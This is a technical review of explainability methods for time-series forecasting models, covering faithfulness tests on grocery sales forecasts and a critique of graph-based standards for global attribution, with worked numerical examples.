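The version based on latent movement was best or tied for best on three of the four datasets. It took 2 to 15 seconds, compared with 20 to 159 for TimeSHAP and 52 to 259 for integrated gradients. The other version, which adds simple linear models fitted to altered copies of the series, did worse on every dataset.

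Li and colleagues do not report variation between runs or include a control ranking that always puts the newest lags first. Recent readings usually matter most in forecasting, so such a ranking might do well without using any latent states.

### Many series and a single forecast

Good average results can hide poor explanations of individual forecasts. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) examines a convolutional network that forecasts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days. The same network forecasts 174,685 series, each for one product in one shop.

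Kechyn explains a forecast by starting from a neutral input and revealing groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when it is revealed, so the contributions add up to the difference between the full forecast and the neutral one. The contributions depend on the order. Suppose the forecast is 10 with neither trend nor promotion, 20 with only the trend, 12 with only the promotion and 40 with both. The trend contributes 10 if it is revealed before the promotion and 28 if it is revealed after, while the promotion's contribution drops from 20 to 2.

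To test faithfulness, Kechyn drew 30 of the 174,685 series at random and ranked the input positions in each by their attribution. Masking the highest-ranked positions first changed the forecasts faster than masking in random order, with an average gap of 0.217. The opposite test starts from a neutral input and restores the highest-ranked positions first, and its average gap was 0.271. Both results were statistically significant and held for five random choices of background data.

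The test results varied with the background data used for SHAP, which suggests that the tested ranking came from SHAP scores. Kechyn calculated these scores for individual time steps, separately from the group contributions. If the ranking did come from SHAP scores, the test does not establish that the group contributions are faithful.

The gaps also varied widely between series, with a standard deviation of 0.24 in the first test and 0.44 in the second. If the gaps were normally distributed, random order would do better than the attribution in about 18% of series in the first test and 27% in the second. A larger sample would make the average gap more precise but would not reduce these shares.

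The study therefore supports the claim that the rankings are better than random on average, but it does not establish this for any single forecast. Even a better-than-random ranking could put the most important input in second place. A retailer who wants to rely on the explanation for one product would need to run the deletion test on that product's series.

Kechyn makes a similar point about promotions. Among 40 series with a reasonable mix of promotion and ordinary days, the median ratio of attribution on promotion days to attribution on other days was 1.02, although about 20% of the series had a ratio above 2. The model therefore makes little use of promotions in the typical series, but this is not true for many products.

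### A graph as the standard for global explanations

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that standard importance scores cannot faithfully summarise a time-series model across all its inputs, no matter how many series they are averaged over. It calls these scores "flat" because each is calculated for one reading without accounting for other readings that may carry that reading's effect.

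The paper's standard for explanations is a graph of the dependencies the model has learned. An arrow runs from an input reading to a forecast value if the forecast still depends on that reading once all the other inputs and forecast values are known. Neural Granger causality is also used to find links between series, but this graph describes a model that has already been trained. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if the directed acyclic graph (DAG) it implies has exactly the same conditional independencies as the model's graph.

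The paper derives two conditions from this standard. Conditional separation requires a score of zero for any reading that adds no information about the forecast once the other inputs are known. On-manifold evaluation requires the same scores for two models that give the same outputs on every input that can occur in the data.

An example with invented numbers shows the first condition. Let x_1 be wind speed in hour 1 and x_2 the PM2.5 level in hour 2, both measured from their averages. The wind carries in pollution, so x_2 = 0.5 · x_1 + noise. The model forecasts hour 3 as

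f_1 = 2 · x_2

Wind affects the forecast only through the later PM2.5 reading, so its score should be zero. But a score based on how the expected forecast varies with wind speed is not zero, because the expected value of f_1 at wind speed x_1 is 2 · 0.5 · x_1 = x_1.

A second model, f_2 = 2 · x_2 − 2 · x_1, does use wind speed. Its expected forecast at a given wind speed is x_1 − 2 · x_1 = −x_1. The effect is the same size as before, so the average absolute score cannot show whether a model uses wind speed.

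Without the noise, x_2 is always 0.5 · x_1, so f_3 = 6 · x_2 − 2 · x_1 equals f_1 on every possible input. The gradient with respect to x_1 is −2 for f_3 but zero for f_1, so gradient saliency violates the second condition.

The paper ran the same three kinds of model with its own constants. The scores for x_1 were:

| Method | f_1 (should be 0) | f_2 (should be above 0) | f_3 (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
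| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These results contradict part of the paper's theory. According to its proof sketch, SHAP gives x_1 a nonzero score in a model like f_1, whether or not SHAP uses the correlations between readings. But if SHAP replaces x_1 and leaves x_2 unchanged, the output of f_1 stays the same, so the score must be zero, as the table confirms. The paper's objection does apply to scores that use correlations, like those that credited body mass index in a model that did not receive it. FIT and WinIT avoid false links here, but they miss the real one in f_2.

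The second condition is more debatable. Changing x_1 while holding x_2 fixed does change f_3, so a gradient correctly reflects what the model computes for that input. The condition rules out such inputs because they never occur. But the paper also proposes to check graphs on real data by intervention. If a reading has no arrow to the forecast, changing it while holding all other inputs fixed should leave the forecast the same. The graph required by the second condition would fail this check for x_1 in f_3.

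The formal definition also has a problem when two features carry exactly the same information. If x_2 is always half of x_1, either reading determines the forecast, so neither adds anything once the other is known. The definition therefore allows no arrow to the forecast, but the paper draws one from x_2. Real models with near-duplicate features, such as PM2.5 and PM10, would come close to this case.

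### The argument applied to single forecasts

The paper covers global explanations, but local scores based on correlations or gradients have the same problems, because the errors arise before any averaging. For example, if the wind speed is 3 units above average, a correlation-based score gives it a credit of 3 for that one forecast by f_1, although changing the wind reading alone would not change the forecast. Likewise, the gradient of f_3 is −2 at every input.

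The graph is still the wrong standard for judging an explanation of a single forecast, because conditional independence is a property of the whole distribution of inputs. If a model uses wind speed only when humidity is high, the graph must include an arrow from wind speed to the forecast. When humidity is low, though, wind speed's correct score is zero, which doesn't match the graph.

Combining local scores into a global graph can introduce a new error. The paper proposes to store each reading's influence on each forecast value in a table, average the tables over many inputs and draw an arrow wherever the average is far enough from zero. If the influences keep their signs, they can cancel. In the model f = x_1 · x_2, where x_2 is equally often 1 and −1, raising x_1 by one changes f by 1 or −1 equally often. The average is zero, so the graph has no arrow from x_1 to f, even though x_1 affects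 every forecast. Averaging absolute values would avoid this.

The table is only a format, and the paper leaves open how to calculate influences that satisfy both conditions. A major obstacle is that conditional separation requires accounting for all the other readings at once, or 1,487 for each reading tested in a model with 31 features over 48 hours. The paper suggests using a smaller set of relevant readings or a simpler model that approximates the original, but it identifies constructing a method that meets the criterion in general as the central open problem.
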